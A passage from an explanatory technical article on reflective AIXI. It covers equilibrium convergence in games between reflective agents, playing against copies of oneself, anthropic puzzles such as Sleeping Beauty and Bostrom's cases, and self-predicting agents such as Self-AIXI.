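mismatcher's forecast: 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.15 + 0.5p.

If the matcher's forecast were above 1/2, the matcher would show heads, so p would be 1 and the mismatcher's forecast would be 0.65. The mismatcher would then show tails, so q would be 0 and the matcher's forecast would be 0.3, a contradiction. A forecast below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. Both forecasts must therefore be 1/2, which requires q = 0.4 and p = 0.7. The oracle makes each agent randomise with the probability that leaves the other indifferent.

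If both weights rise to 0.9, q becomes about 0.489 and p about 0.522, so both probabilities approach 1/2 as the agents learn.

### When the agents do not know the game

In a more general setting, the agents do not know the rules of the game or even that other agents exist. Each agent has a prior over the reflective class of environments, which includes the actual game with the other agents in it. The agents' beliefs therefore still contain a grain of truth, but this no longer guarantees that they converge to equilibrium.

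Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that have dogmatic priors and play matching pennies. A dogmatic prior makes an agent expect zero reward forever if it deviates from a given policy. The matcher's prior makes it repeat heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher's prior makes it always show heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, so its average reward is 2/3 and the mismatcher's is 1/3.

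This is not an equilibrium, because the matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the mismatcher could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent keeps its current policy as long as the value it expects from that policy stays above a small threshold. With γ = 0.9, the actual value never falls below 0.63 for the matcher or 0.29 for the mismatcher. Both agents learn to predict their own rewards correctly, so their expected values also stay above the threshold and they never deviate.

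An agent that knew the rules would not accept 1/3, because it could get 1/2 by playing 50–50, whatever its opponent did. It would also know that matching pennies does not allow the punishments that dogmatic priors rely on. In other games whose rules it knows, an agent may still fear punishment by an opponent, but only punishment that the rules allow.

### Thompson samplers reach equilibrium

Agents that explore enough do learn to play near-best responses in unknown games. Leike and colleagues consider a game from the reflective class in which every agent's policy is also in the class and is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is an ε-best response then converges to 1. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and follows an optimal policy for it, meets both conditions.

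The proof considers each agent separately, treating the game and the other agents as a single environment. This environment belongs to the reflective class because the other agents' policies do. Since the agent is asymptotically optimal, the expected difference between the best achievable value and the agent's value goes to zero, and so does the probability of a large difference. For example, if the expected difference is 0.001, the probability that the difference is 0.05 or more is at most 2 per cent. With two such agents, the probability that both are within 0.05 of their best achievable values is at least 96 per cent.

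The agents may have different discount factors and draw new environments at different times. In matching pennies, two Thompson samplers with the same discount factor both approach a value of 1/2. Leike concludes that they must play roughly 50–50 most of the time, since otherwise one could exploit the other.

This theorem covers far more games than the one for known repeated games, and it concerns the agents' actual policies, not just play that resembles an equilibrium. But it guarantees only that an ε-equilibrium is very likely at any given late step. The agents may never settle into one permanently, because Thompson samplers may go on exploring forever. The equilibrium may also be a poor one, for example if the agents have fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward.

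The theorem also doesn't guarantee best responses after histories that never occur. If two samplers settle into a routine in which neither ever makes a certain move, they may have learned little about what follows it and might respond to it badly. Agents that know each other's programs would still respond optimally. Leike and colleagues consider the weaker form of equilibrium unavoidable when agents have to learn the game from their own play.

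### Why Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply

Several theorems had suggested that the grain of truth problem has no general solution. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) starts with an example in which each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin every round and tries to learn the bias. Each player could learn to predict such an opponent, but a player who best-responds to the observed frequencies is not tossing a coin, so both players are wrong about each other. In Nachbar's words, it is as though each player were certain of being "more sophisticated than his opponent". *Belief Learning* gives a similar example with players who remember only the last k rounds, where a best response requires a longer memory.

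Nachbar proves that this problem is general. In Leike's version of the theorem, no class of policies can have all of the following properties:

- **Learnability:** each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for some fixed ε, every random policy in the class has a deterministic companion in the class. The random policy always gives the companion's action a probability above ε.
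- **Consistency:** each agent has an ε-best response in the class.

The theorem applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which the most an agent can guarantee itself by committing to a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to. Matching pennies meets both conditions. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first because defecting is always better within a single round, so the trigger policies are not a counterexample to the theorem.

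Nachbar's proof gives each policy an "evil twin". A player who learns to predict this opponent accurately would discover that the policy is not optimal against it. In matching pennies, any policy for the matcher has a deterministic companion, by purity. The evil twin is a mismatcher that always shows the opposite of the companion's action. This opponent is deterministic, so by learnability the matcher learns to predict it and could win every round. But the matcher's policy keeps showing the losing side with probability above ε, so it is not a best response. The argument works for every policy in the class, which contradicts consistency.

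The reflective class is learnable, cautious, symmetric and consistent, but it violates purity. Leike shows this with a policy that, like the earlier program, goes through the list of all programs and at step t does the opposite of what the oracle answers about the tth program. When this policy reaches a deterministic policy on the list, it gives that policy's action probability zero, so no deterministic policy in the class can be its companion.

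An opponent that tries to be the evil twin of a reflective agent has to ask the oracle what the agent will do, so in a tie the opponent's action may become random too. The agent then can't exploit the opponent, and randomising may be a best response.

Letting ordinary programs flip coins is not enough to avoid the problem, because Nachbar proved in 1997 that the class of all such programs is inconsistent when the players care mostly about the current round. Norman (2022) argues that convergence requires only optimal play to be learnable, not every policy in the class. This weaker requirement is consistent with best responses in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

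### Why randomly perturbed rewards do not apply

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's rewards. Suppose the matcher gets 1 for matching on heads and 0.95 for matching on tails. If it cares only about the current round, it is indifferent between heads and tails only when its forecast of heads is exactly 0.95/1.95, or about 0.487. Because the distribution is continuous, such a tie has probability zero, so the players almost never randomise. If they could predict each other's deterministic actions, one of them would exploit the other. So the players either fail to predict each other or fail to play best responses.

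Leike gives two reasons why this does not contradict the results for reflective agents. First, the reflective class is countable and every member has positive weight, so it cannot cover rewards that can be arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can adjust the forecasts until the values of two actions are equal. In the example, it can move the forecast to 0.95/1.95, just as it moved the earlier forecasts to 1/2.

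*Belief Learning* explains why it matters whether the actual rewards have positive prior probability. If they do, a player who learns to predict play eventually forecasts as well as if it knew the opponent's rewards. With a continuous distribution over rewards, the player keeps learning about them but never learns enough to predict the opponent's exact actions. Play can then look random to someone who does not know the rewards, even though each player's actions are deterministic.

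The reflective results therefore do not refute Foster and Young. The reflective results cover every computable table of rewards, including any that someone could write down, but a continuous distribution over reward tables gives the computable ones a total probability of zero.

### The assumption of a shared oracle

All these convergence results assume that the agents use the same reflective oracle. In the matching pennies example, the probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 work only as a pair, because each makes the other agent indifferent between its two actions. If the agents used different oracles, one agent's class might not contain the other's actual policy, in which case the grain-of-truth condition would fail.

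A shared oracle can also coordinate agents that know each other's programs. Suppose two approaching drivers pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Either outcome is consistent with the conditions for a reflective oracle. If the drivers share an oracle that makes both keep left, they pass safely. If they use different oracles, one might keep left while the other keeps right.

Nachbar concludes that learnability and consistency together require a kind of equilibrium assumption in the players' beliefs. In the reflective theory, the shared oracle provides this assumption. The agents do not start out knowing each other's policies, but the class they learn over already contains mutually consistent answers about what they will all do.

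Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that they find hard to justify. They think the existence of limit-computable reflective oracles makes a grain of truth at least distantly plausible for humans. People model others as roughly their equals in computing power, and their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops, but it does not explain why everyone's reasoning would stop in the same way.

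The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence in this case even if the actual environment never calls the oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the reflective class. More speculatively, they suggest that members of the same culture or parts of a single mind might share something like an oracle.

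*Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution to the grain of truth problem. Infra-Bayesian agents can use partial models, so they may not need a hypothesis that fully describes an opponent.

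## What reflective AIXI does when its environment runs its own program

Reflective AIXI's policy belongs to the reflective class, so some of its hypotheses describe environments that run the agent's own program. A simple case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, which philosophers call the twin prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in games between reflective agents in general, the two players must have the same prior and discount factor, and the program does the same thing in both places after a given history.

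### Playing once against a copy

Suppose the agent and the copy play a single round, with these rewards for the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that the agent knows its environment. This environment runs the agent's program on the same history, uses the output as the copy's move and gives the agent its reward. The copy then cooperates with the same probability as the agent. If the program randomises, the two moves may still differ, because each run makes its own call to the oracle.

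Let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 0.7q to the agent, and defecting is worth q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.7q, which is 0.3 more whatever q is. When the agent asks the oracle which action is better, the oracle must therefore answer "defect" with certainty, and the copy gets the same answer. Both defect and receive 0.3, although both would have received 0.7 if their shared program had cooperated.

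A different reflective oracle would not change this. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs that choose actions this way play a Nash equilibrium of any one-shot game, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

In other games, playing against a copy rules out some equilibria. Suppose each player gets 1 if the two moves differ and 0 if they match. Two different programs could get 1 each if one always went left and the other always went right. A program and its copy go left with the same probability, which must be 1/2 for the same reason as in matching pennies, so each gets 1/2 on average.

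### Why the resemblance does not count

Reflective AIXI makes the same forecast, q, for the copy whether it considers cooperating or defecting, because its environments treat its action as an input. To value either action, the agent gives that action to the environment, which then runs the copy on the history before the action. In the definition by Leike and colleagues, only percepts change the weights of the hypotheses, so considering a different action doesn't change them. A person in this position might instead reason that the copy will do whatever they do, so they should cooperate.

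Fallenstein and colleagues describe their oracle machines as an implementation of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. In their example, a robot inside a simulated world evaluates an action by simulating what would happen if that action replaced the output signal of its decision-making component. A copy elsewhere in the world has its own output signal, which is not replaced.

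The separation between the two signals is an assumption about the causal model. Fallenstein and colleagues require only that the model match the real world when its input is the action the agent actually takes. For games, they use a model that replaces one player's move and runs the other players' programs as usual. In the twin case, a model that replaces both moves would also meet the requirement if the program is deterministic. Under that model, cooperating would be worth 0.7 and defecting 0.3, so the agent would cooperate. The two models differ only about actions the agent does not take.

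Fallenstein and colleagues also compare their conditions on the oracle with self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss as an extension of causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if the agent still judges its effects to be best after taking into account the evidence that it chose that action. Cooperating with a copy is not self-ratifying, because an agent that learns it will cooperate can infer that the copy will too, and defecting would then earn 1 instead of 0.7. Defecting is self-ratifying, because against a copy that defects, defecting earns 0.3 and cooperating earns nothing.

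An agent that treats its own action as evidence about the copy may choose differently. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) expects a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions to behave differently against copies of itself, but he has not studied the case.

### The same oracle with another decision rule

Programs with a reflective oracle can also cooperate with their copies if they choose actions by another rule. The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality* describes a program that uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities of cooperating. It then checks whether a small change in both probabilities would benefit both players. If so, it shifts its own probability slightly in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves its probability unchanged.

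Suppose the oracle's answers implied that both players cooperate with probability 0.5, and each expects a reward of 0.5. If both probabilities rose by 0.1, each player would expect 0.04 more. The program would therefore cooperate slightly more often than the oracle's answers implied, so those answers are inconsistent. Answers are consistent only if, to within the precision of the estimates, no joint change would help both players, which rules out mutual defection.

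This first version is easy to exploit. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates and gets nothing, because that is the only available outcome that no joint change can improve for both. A second version defects whenever it would otherwise get less than it can guarantee itself, which is 0.3 in this game. Against a copy of itself, it still reaches an outcome that no joint change can improve for both. The post also considers programs that insist on a larger share, and two of these defect against each other if their demands are incompatible.

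The rule doesn't always lead to the best outcome in other games. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a stag alone earns nothing. Hunting a hare earns a smaller but safe reward. If both hunt hares, a small shift toward stags lowers both rewards, so the program stays with hares.

### Two hypotheses that fit equally well

Now suppose that the agent has to learn its environment. It plays the same game round after round, sees the copy's move each time, and has a prior over the whole reflective class. Two of its hypotheses are:

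- **"The environment runs my program."** The other player's move is the output of the agent's program on the same history. This hypothesis is true.
- **"The environment repeats my move."** The other player's move is whatever the agent has just done. This hypothesis is in the class because an environment receives the agent's latest action as an input and can simply copy it.

If the program does not randomise, the agent and the copy always make the same move. Both hypotheses then give every percept probability 1, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value however many rounds are played. The true hypothesis has to specify the agent's program, including its prior and discount factor, whereas the false one needs only a few instructions. If the true hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe, the false one always has 2^100 times its weight.

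The agent can't find out by trying something new, either. If it cooperates in round 50 to see what happens, the copy runs the same program and cooperates in round 50 too.

The effect on the agent's choice is easiest to see in a small model, worked here from the definitions. It contains only these two hypotheses and counts only the reward in the current round. Let w be the weight of "repeats my move". Under this hypothesis, cooperating earns 0.7 and defecting earns 0.3, so cooperating is worth 0.4 more. Under "runs my program", defecting is worth 0.3 more, as before. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

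0.4w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.3,

which is positive when w is above 3/7. If the two descriptions are equally long, w is 1/2 and the agent already cooperates. The copy has the same beliefs and also cooperates, so both receive 0.7.

The agent gets the better outcome because it wrongly believes that its move causes the other player's move. If an agent knew its environment, it would defect and get 0.3. If the agent also counted later rounds, it would have to consider how the copy's future moves depend on its current move, so its threshold might differ from 3/7.

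### Learning to cooperate when there are other hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a similar case. Their agents also count only the current round's reward, and their priors contain the copying environment together with many ordinary policies the opponent might follow. The agents start by defecting. Each round of mutual defection rules out some of the ordinary policies but always fits the copying environment, so the copying environment gains weight. If it gains enough, both agents switch to cooperation.

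One example uses the rewards from the earlier table and gives the copying environment a prior weight of 0.1. Five per cent of the remaining weight is on "always defects". The other policies defect for a while and then cooperate, and each round rules out half of those remaining.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Share of the other hypotheses' prior weight that still fits | Weight of "repeats my move" |
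|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.50 |

After four rounds the weight is above 3/7 (about 0.43), so both agents cooperate in the fifth round. The copying environment gives every matching move probability 1, so the weight can't fall as long as their moves match, and the agents cooperate forever.

If "always defects" had 20 per cent of the remaining weight instead of 5, the weight of the copying environment would level off at about 0.36, and the agents would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues derive the exact condition for cooperation in their example, where the rewards put the threshold at 1/2. The agents come to cooperate if the prior weight of the copying environment is above m/(1 + m), where m is the share of the other hypotheses' weight on opponents that defect forever against a player who also defects. If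 m is 0.2, the copying environment needs a prior weight above 1/6.

When weights are based on description length, a single bit can determine whether the agents cooperate. "The other player repeats my move" and "the other player always defects" both have short descriptions and fit a history of mutual defection. Suppose all other hypotheses have negligible weight. If the two descriptions are equally long, w is 1/2 and the agents cooperate, but if the copying hypothesis is one bit longer, w is 1/3 and they defect. The choice of universal machine can easily change a description length by one bit, so the definition of reflective AIXI does not determine whether the agent learns to cooperate with its copy.

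Meulemans and colleagues point out that believing in a copying environment is causally wrong, since the opponent is a separate agent. They also find it hard to justify giving this hypothesis a large prior weight.

### How random moves would reveal the copy

The agent can distinguish the hypotheses "repeats my move" and "runs my program" if it and its copy randomize independently. If the program cooperates with probability 1/2, their moves differ half the time. One mismatch refutes "repeats my move". Each match doubles the weight of "repeats my move" relative to "runs my program", because the first hypothesis gave the copy's move probability 1 and the second gave it 1/2.

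Reflective AIXI randomises only when two actions have exactly the same value. In matching pennies, the oracle creates such ties by adjusting the players' probabilities. It can't do so here, because the difference in value, 0.7w − 0.3, does not depend on the copy's probability of cooperating. In the two-hypothesis model, the actions tie only if w is exactly 3/7.

Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it, does separate the two. Suppose a sampler plays against a copy of itself, draws a new hypothesis every round, and starts with w = 2/3. It cooperates when it draws "repeats my move" and defects when it draws "runs my program". The copy makes its own draw, so their moves differ in the first round with probability 2 · (2/3) · (1/3) = 4/9. A mismatch rules out "repeats my move" for both samplers, so they defect from then on.

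If both cooperate instead, the odds in favour of "repeats my move" rise from 2 to 3, and mismatches become rarer. With odds of n to 1, the chance of a mismatch is 2n/(n + 1)², or roughly 2/n, and each round of mutual cooperation raises n by only one. These chances still add up to infinity, so a mismatch eventually occurs with probability 1. The samplers therefore learn the truth and end up with 0.3 each, whereas two copies of reflective AIXI that never learn it may keep receiving 0.7.

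### Why Kalai and Lehrer's players cannot hold this belief

The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem are uncertain only about each other's policies. Meulemans and colleagues explain that these players assume everyone moves independently within a round, so an opponent's current move can't depend on the player's own. "The other player repeats my move" violates this assumption because it describes an environment that sees the agent's move first, rather than a policy.

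A reflective agent that knows it is playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has no such hypothesis. If it cares only about the current round, it always defects, even against a copy of itself. If it also cares about later rounds, it may cooperate, but only because it expects its opponent to punish defection.

Without the independence assumption, the agents may settle into what Kalai and Lehrer call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal under its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. In repeated games with known rules, every subjective equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium. This fails when the rules are unknown. For example, two agents who care only about the current round can both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each believes its environment copies it, but such agents never cooperate in a Nash equilibrium.

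Subjective equilibrium is a weak requirement in unknown environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some choice of beliefs.

### Worlds that contain many copies

An environment may also contain several agents that have the same program and have seen the same history. Each hypothesis predicts a single stream of percepts, so it has to specify which of these agents receives that stream, and the extra description affects the hypothesis's weight. Once the description lengths are fixed, reflective AIXI's prior determines the answers to anthropic questions about what to believe when one might be any of several observers.

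Suppose two worlds have equally long descriptions. The first contains one agent with the current history and the second contains eight. Three extra bits are enough to specify one of the eight, so each of the eight hypotheses has 2^(−3) = 1/8 of the weight of the one-copy world. Together they have the same weight as the one-copy world, so the agent considers the two worlds equally likely.

This agrees with the self-sampling assumption, which takes each world's probability as given and divides it among the observers in that world. The rival self-indication assumption multiplies a world's probability by the number of observers in it, which would make the second world eight times as likely as the first.

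The agreement depends on each copy taking three more bits to specify than the single agent. In general, if each of N copies takes b more bits, their total weight relative to the one-copy world is N · 2^(−b).

| Extra bits for each of eight copies | Total weight relative to the one-copy world |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/4 |

The first row is possible if an agent's description includes its location. Suppose both worlds have 1,024 places where an agent could be. Specifying a place takes ten bits in either world, so describing any one of the eight copies takes no more bits than describing the single agent. The result then matches the self-indication assumption. If there is a short way to say "the only agent with this history", the single agent's description no longer needs to include its location, and the three-bit calculation applies again.

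The copies can also differ in description length. If one stands at the centre of its world and the others are scattered at random, the central copy has a shorter description, so the agent considers itself more likely to be that one. A complicated rule could even locate the agent in a rock by translating the scratches on it into the agent's exact history, but the rule takes many bits to state, so this hypothesis gets very little weight.

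Only agents with exactly the same history count as possible locations, because the percepts rule out all the others. This greatly weakens the doomsday argument, which is that humanity will probably end soon, given our early position among all the humans who will ever live. That argument has force only if we might have been any of those humans, but a reflective AIXI with a long and detailed history usually shares it with no other agent. Its evidence about the causes of extinction would also soon outweigh any effect on the prior.

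### Bostrom's thought experiments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised several cases to test such principles. In the first, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, so the men cannot see their beards.

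If the coin's result takes one bit, and after heads one more bit specifies the room, the weights are 1/2 for tails, 1/4 for heads with a black beard and 1/4 for heads with a white beard. A reflective AIXI in one of the rooms gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the lights go on and it sees a black beard, it rules out the white-bearded case and the probability of tails rises to 2/3. The self-sampling assumption gives the same answers, while the self-indication assumption gives 1/3 before the lights go on and 1/2 after. If the white-bearded man's room took three bits to specify instead of one, reflective AIXI would give tails a probability of 8/13, or about 62 per cent, before the lights go on, and still 2/3 after seeing a black beard.

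In another case, Adam and Eve know that if they have sex, Eve may become pregnant, and that they would then have billions of descendants who live in misery. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if there were billions of people, they would be extraordinarily unlikely to be the first two, so Eve almost certainly won't become pregnant.

Suppose Eve is a reflective AIXI whose history already rules out that she is anyone else. Two hypotheses remain, one in which she would become pregnant and one in which she would not. Both specify the world, one bit for her fertility, and her location, so they have equal weight. If sex is worth 1 and causing the misery is worth −10, the expected value of having sex is 1 − 0.5 · 10 = −4, so Eve refuses. Her location takes the same number of bits to specify however many descendants she has, contrary to the serpent's assumption that she becomes harder to specify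 when more people live after her.

Bostrom's other cases have the same structure. In one, Adam resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer walks past, and expects this to make the deer likely to appear. The hypotheses with and without a deer again need the same number of bits to specify Adam's location, so his resolution doesn't affect their odds.

### When Eve might be one of her descendants

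The answer is less clear if every descendant, before making the same choice, has had exactly the same percepts as Eve. The agent then does not know whether it is Eve. Suppose there would be a billion descendants, each taking 24 more bits to specify than Eve. Their total weight is then 10^9 · 2^(−24), or about 60, times the weight of either hypothesis about Eve.

If the agent is a descendant, it will suffer whatever it does, so having sex gains it 1. If the agent is Eve, it loses 9 by having sex if she is fertile and gains 1 if she is not. Weighting these cases by 60, 1 and 1 gives having sex a total advantage of 60 − 9 + 1 = 52, so the agent does it.

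However, the descendants have a total weight of 60 only if Eve's program chooses sex. If it doesn't, they exist only in worlds where Eve does something other than what her program outputs, and a hypothesis about such a world has to describe this exception. If the description takes 20 bits, the descendants' total weight falls from 60 to about 0.00006. The agent is then almost certainly Eve, who would lose 8 in total by having sex, so she refuses.

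Both choices are therefore self-consistent, and the reflective oracle determines which one the agent makes. A third possibility is that the program chooses sex with probability 2/15. The descendants then exist in only that fraction of cases, so their weight is about 8. The advantage of sex is 8 − 9 + 1 = 0, so the oracle may randomise.

The same thing can happen whenever an agent decides whether to create others that cannot tell themselves apart from it, if creating them harms the creator but making the same choice benefits them. The agent's policy affects how likely it is to be one of the created agents. Reflective AIXI ignores this effect when it compares two actions, because it considers only what each action causes.

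### Copies separated by memory loss

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the copies are the same person on different days. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday.

Reflective AIXI's definition assumes that the agent remembers its whole history, so it does not directly cover memory loss. One way to include it is to have the environment start a second run of the agent's program with the altered history and pass that run's rewards to the original agent. Without those rewards, what happened after the memory loss would not affect the original agent's choices.

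If specifying the coin's result takes one bit and, given tails, specifying the day takes another, the probabilities on waking are 1/2 for heads and 1/4 each for Monday and Tuesday with tails. Different description lengths would change these numbers. If Monday is equally easy to describe after heads and after tails, but a Tuesday waking with erased memory takes many more bits to describe, the probabilities might be closer to 49 per cent for heads, 49 per cent for Monday with tails and 2 per cent for Tuesday with tails.

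Take the first set of probabilities and suppose that a bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

- On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that wins 15.10 on tails and loses 14.90 on heads.
- At each waking, she can accept a bet that wins 10.10 on heads and loses 9.90 on tails.

At each waking, accepting has an expected value of 0.10. This is another game against a copy, in which her choice on one day does not cause her choice on the other, so she accepts every time. After tails she loses 9.90 twice, and refusing at every waking would have been better on average.

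The Sunday bet also has an expected value of 0.10. If she accepts every bet, she loses 14.90 − 10.10 = 4.80 after heads and 19.80 − 15.10 = 4.70 after tails. She can work this out on Sunday, so she refuses the first bet if the later ones depend on it. If the bookmaker will offer the later bets anyway, she accepts the first, because she expects to take the others whether or not she does.

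## Agents that also predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI does not predict its own actions. Its environments take each action as an input, and when it plans ahead, it assumes it will take the best action at every later step. Several newer designs predict their own actions as well as percepts. Such an agent can learn that it does not always act as planned, and it can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents.

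### Why an ordinary predictor is not enough

The most direct design runs Solomonoff induction over the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but it forecasts the result of an action by conditioning its predictor on both the history and that action. Each hypothesis therefore gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to the action as well as to the percepts.

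Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but nobody had proved it. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the convergence theorem does not apply to a record that includes the agent's own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter give a worst-case example in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, so the percept repeats the action. The record then consists of doubled bits, which Lattimore and colleagues showed the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn. For some sequences of actions, the joint predictor gives the correct percepts a probability that tends to zero. AIXI's own mixture, by contrast, learns this environment whatever the actions are. Normalising the joint predictor restores learning in deterministic environments, but whether it does so in random ones is an open question. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI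 would ever choose such a harmful sequence of actions itself.

A reflective predictor of the same record avoids the problem. The agent's policy and every environment in the reflective class are programs with access to the oracle. Another such program can run the policy and the environment together, so the predictor's hypotheses include the true source of the record.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues (2023) keep actions and percepts apart in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over its own possible policies, which it updates on actions. In the reflective setting, these are ξᴼ and ζ, the dominant mixture of policies. After the history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest

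Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξᴼ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)·r + γ·V(ζ, ξᴼ, hae)].

AIXI's formula uses the best achievable value after hae. Self-AIXI's formula instead uses V(ζ, ξᴼ, hae), the value of continuing as ζ predicts, so Self-AIXI never searches through its later choices. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as the extreme case of a common practice in reinforcement learning, where a system runs a compute-intensive search and then trains a model to predict what the search would choose.

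The one-step improvements can build on each other. At first the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Once ζ has learned to predict these improvements, the value V includes them, so the agent in effect looks two steps ahead when it next chooses, and so on.

When the agent considers an action, it updates ζ on that action to predict what it will do afterwards. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original paper leaves out this update, probably by mistake. The agent does not update the environment mixture in this way, so considering an action changes its predictions of its own later behaviour but not its beliefs about which environment it is in.

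ζ can learn the agent's behaviour only if the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues proved that, for any typed reflective oracle O and any dominant ζ and ξᴼ, the reflective class of policies contains a Self-AIXI policy for that pair. The proof follows the one for reflective AIXI, with Q in place of the best achievable value.

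### When the agent does not trust itself

Self-AIXI can miss a good plan because it predicts that it might not carry the plan out. Wyeth gives the example of an agent whose goal is to reach another island. The agent can swim well, but it could also choose to sink once it is in the water, so it may stay ashore if it assigns a high enough probability to sinking.

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 at each step on the first island and at the step when it jumps. Swimming then earns 1 at every later step, and sinking earns 0. With γ = 0.9, jumping and swimming is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. If ζ assigns probability 0.3 to the agent swimming after a jump, the agent values jumping at 0.05 + 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.32. Staying is worth 0.5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will make the best choice in the water.

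Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by assumption. An agent's shortfall is the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent predicts for itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' statement of the assumption, the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action, for some α below 1/γ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the ratio of the two shortfalls must therefore be below about 1.11. In the example, the shortfall is 0.7 after jumping and 0.45 after staying, so the ratio is about 1.56.

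The condition guarantees convergence. Once ζ predicts the agent accurately, the current shortfall is at most γ times the shortfall after the worst next action, so it is at most γ(1 + α) times the expected shortfall at the next step. Since this factor is below 1, repeating the argument over more and more steps shows that the shortfall converges to zero.

But nobody has shown that any pair of policy and environment classes meets the condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff mixtures do not. Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, because it takes for granted that the agent knows it would swim.

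In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) remove the condition by adding random exploration. At each step, their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability τ and its usual action otherwise. If the two classes contain the true environment and the agent's own policy, then with probability 1 the agent's value eventually stays within a fixed margin of the best achievable value. Random actions contribute at most 2τ/(1 − γ) to this margin, a bound of 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.005.

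Exploration helps because the agent's forecasts converge to the truth only for behaviour that has a real chance of occurring. With two actions and τ = 0.01, every action has a probability of at least 0.005, so any given series of three actions has a probability of at least one in 8 million. An error in the forecast for that series therefore causes an error at least one 8-millionth as large in the forecast of what actually happens. The second error goes to zero, so the first does too. The islander eventually jumps by accident, and then swims unless a second accident makes it sink. Like Thompson sampling, exploration can also lead an agent into a trap.

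Kim and Lee also define an agent that predicts its discounted reward directly from the history and the action it is considering, without modeling its environment. That reward depends on what the agent will do later, so it needs hypotheses about itself even in a simple world without other agents. Kim and Lee obtain a suitable class of hypotheses from a reflective oracle.

### One reflective predictor for everything

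Wyeth's agent replaces the two mixtures with a single reflective predictor J over the joint record of actions and percepts. For each action, it calculates the expected discounted reward given the history and that action, using J to predict both its own later actions and the percepts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it.

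Wyeth shows that the probability J assigns to a record is always within a constant factor of the probability assigned by Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures. J's probability for a record is the product of its action forecasts, A, and its percept forecasts, P.

1. A program with access to the oracle can draw actions from ζ and percepts from ξᴼ. This program is one of J's hypotheses, so A · P ≥ c · ζ · ξᴼ for some constant c > 0.
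2. J's action forecasts define a policy in the reflective class, and its percept forecasts define an environment in the class. So ζ ≥ c′ · A and ξᴼ ≥ c″ · P for some positive constants c′ and c″.

The first two inequalities together give P ≥ c · c′ · ξᴼ. Unlike joint AIXI's percept forecasts, J's therefore dominate every environment in the reflective class, whatever the agent does. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and that the joint agent can learn that they are not. But the two agents start with different priors, and results on dogmatic priors show that changing a prior by a constant factor can permanently change an agent's behaviour.

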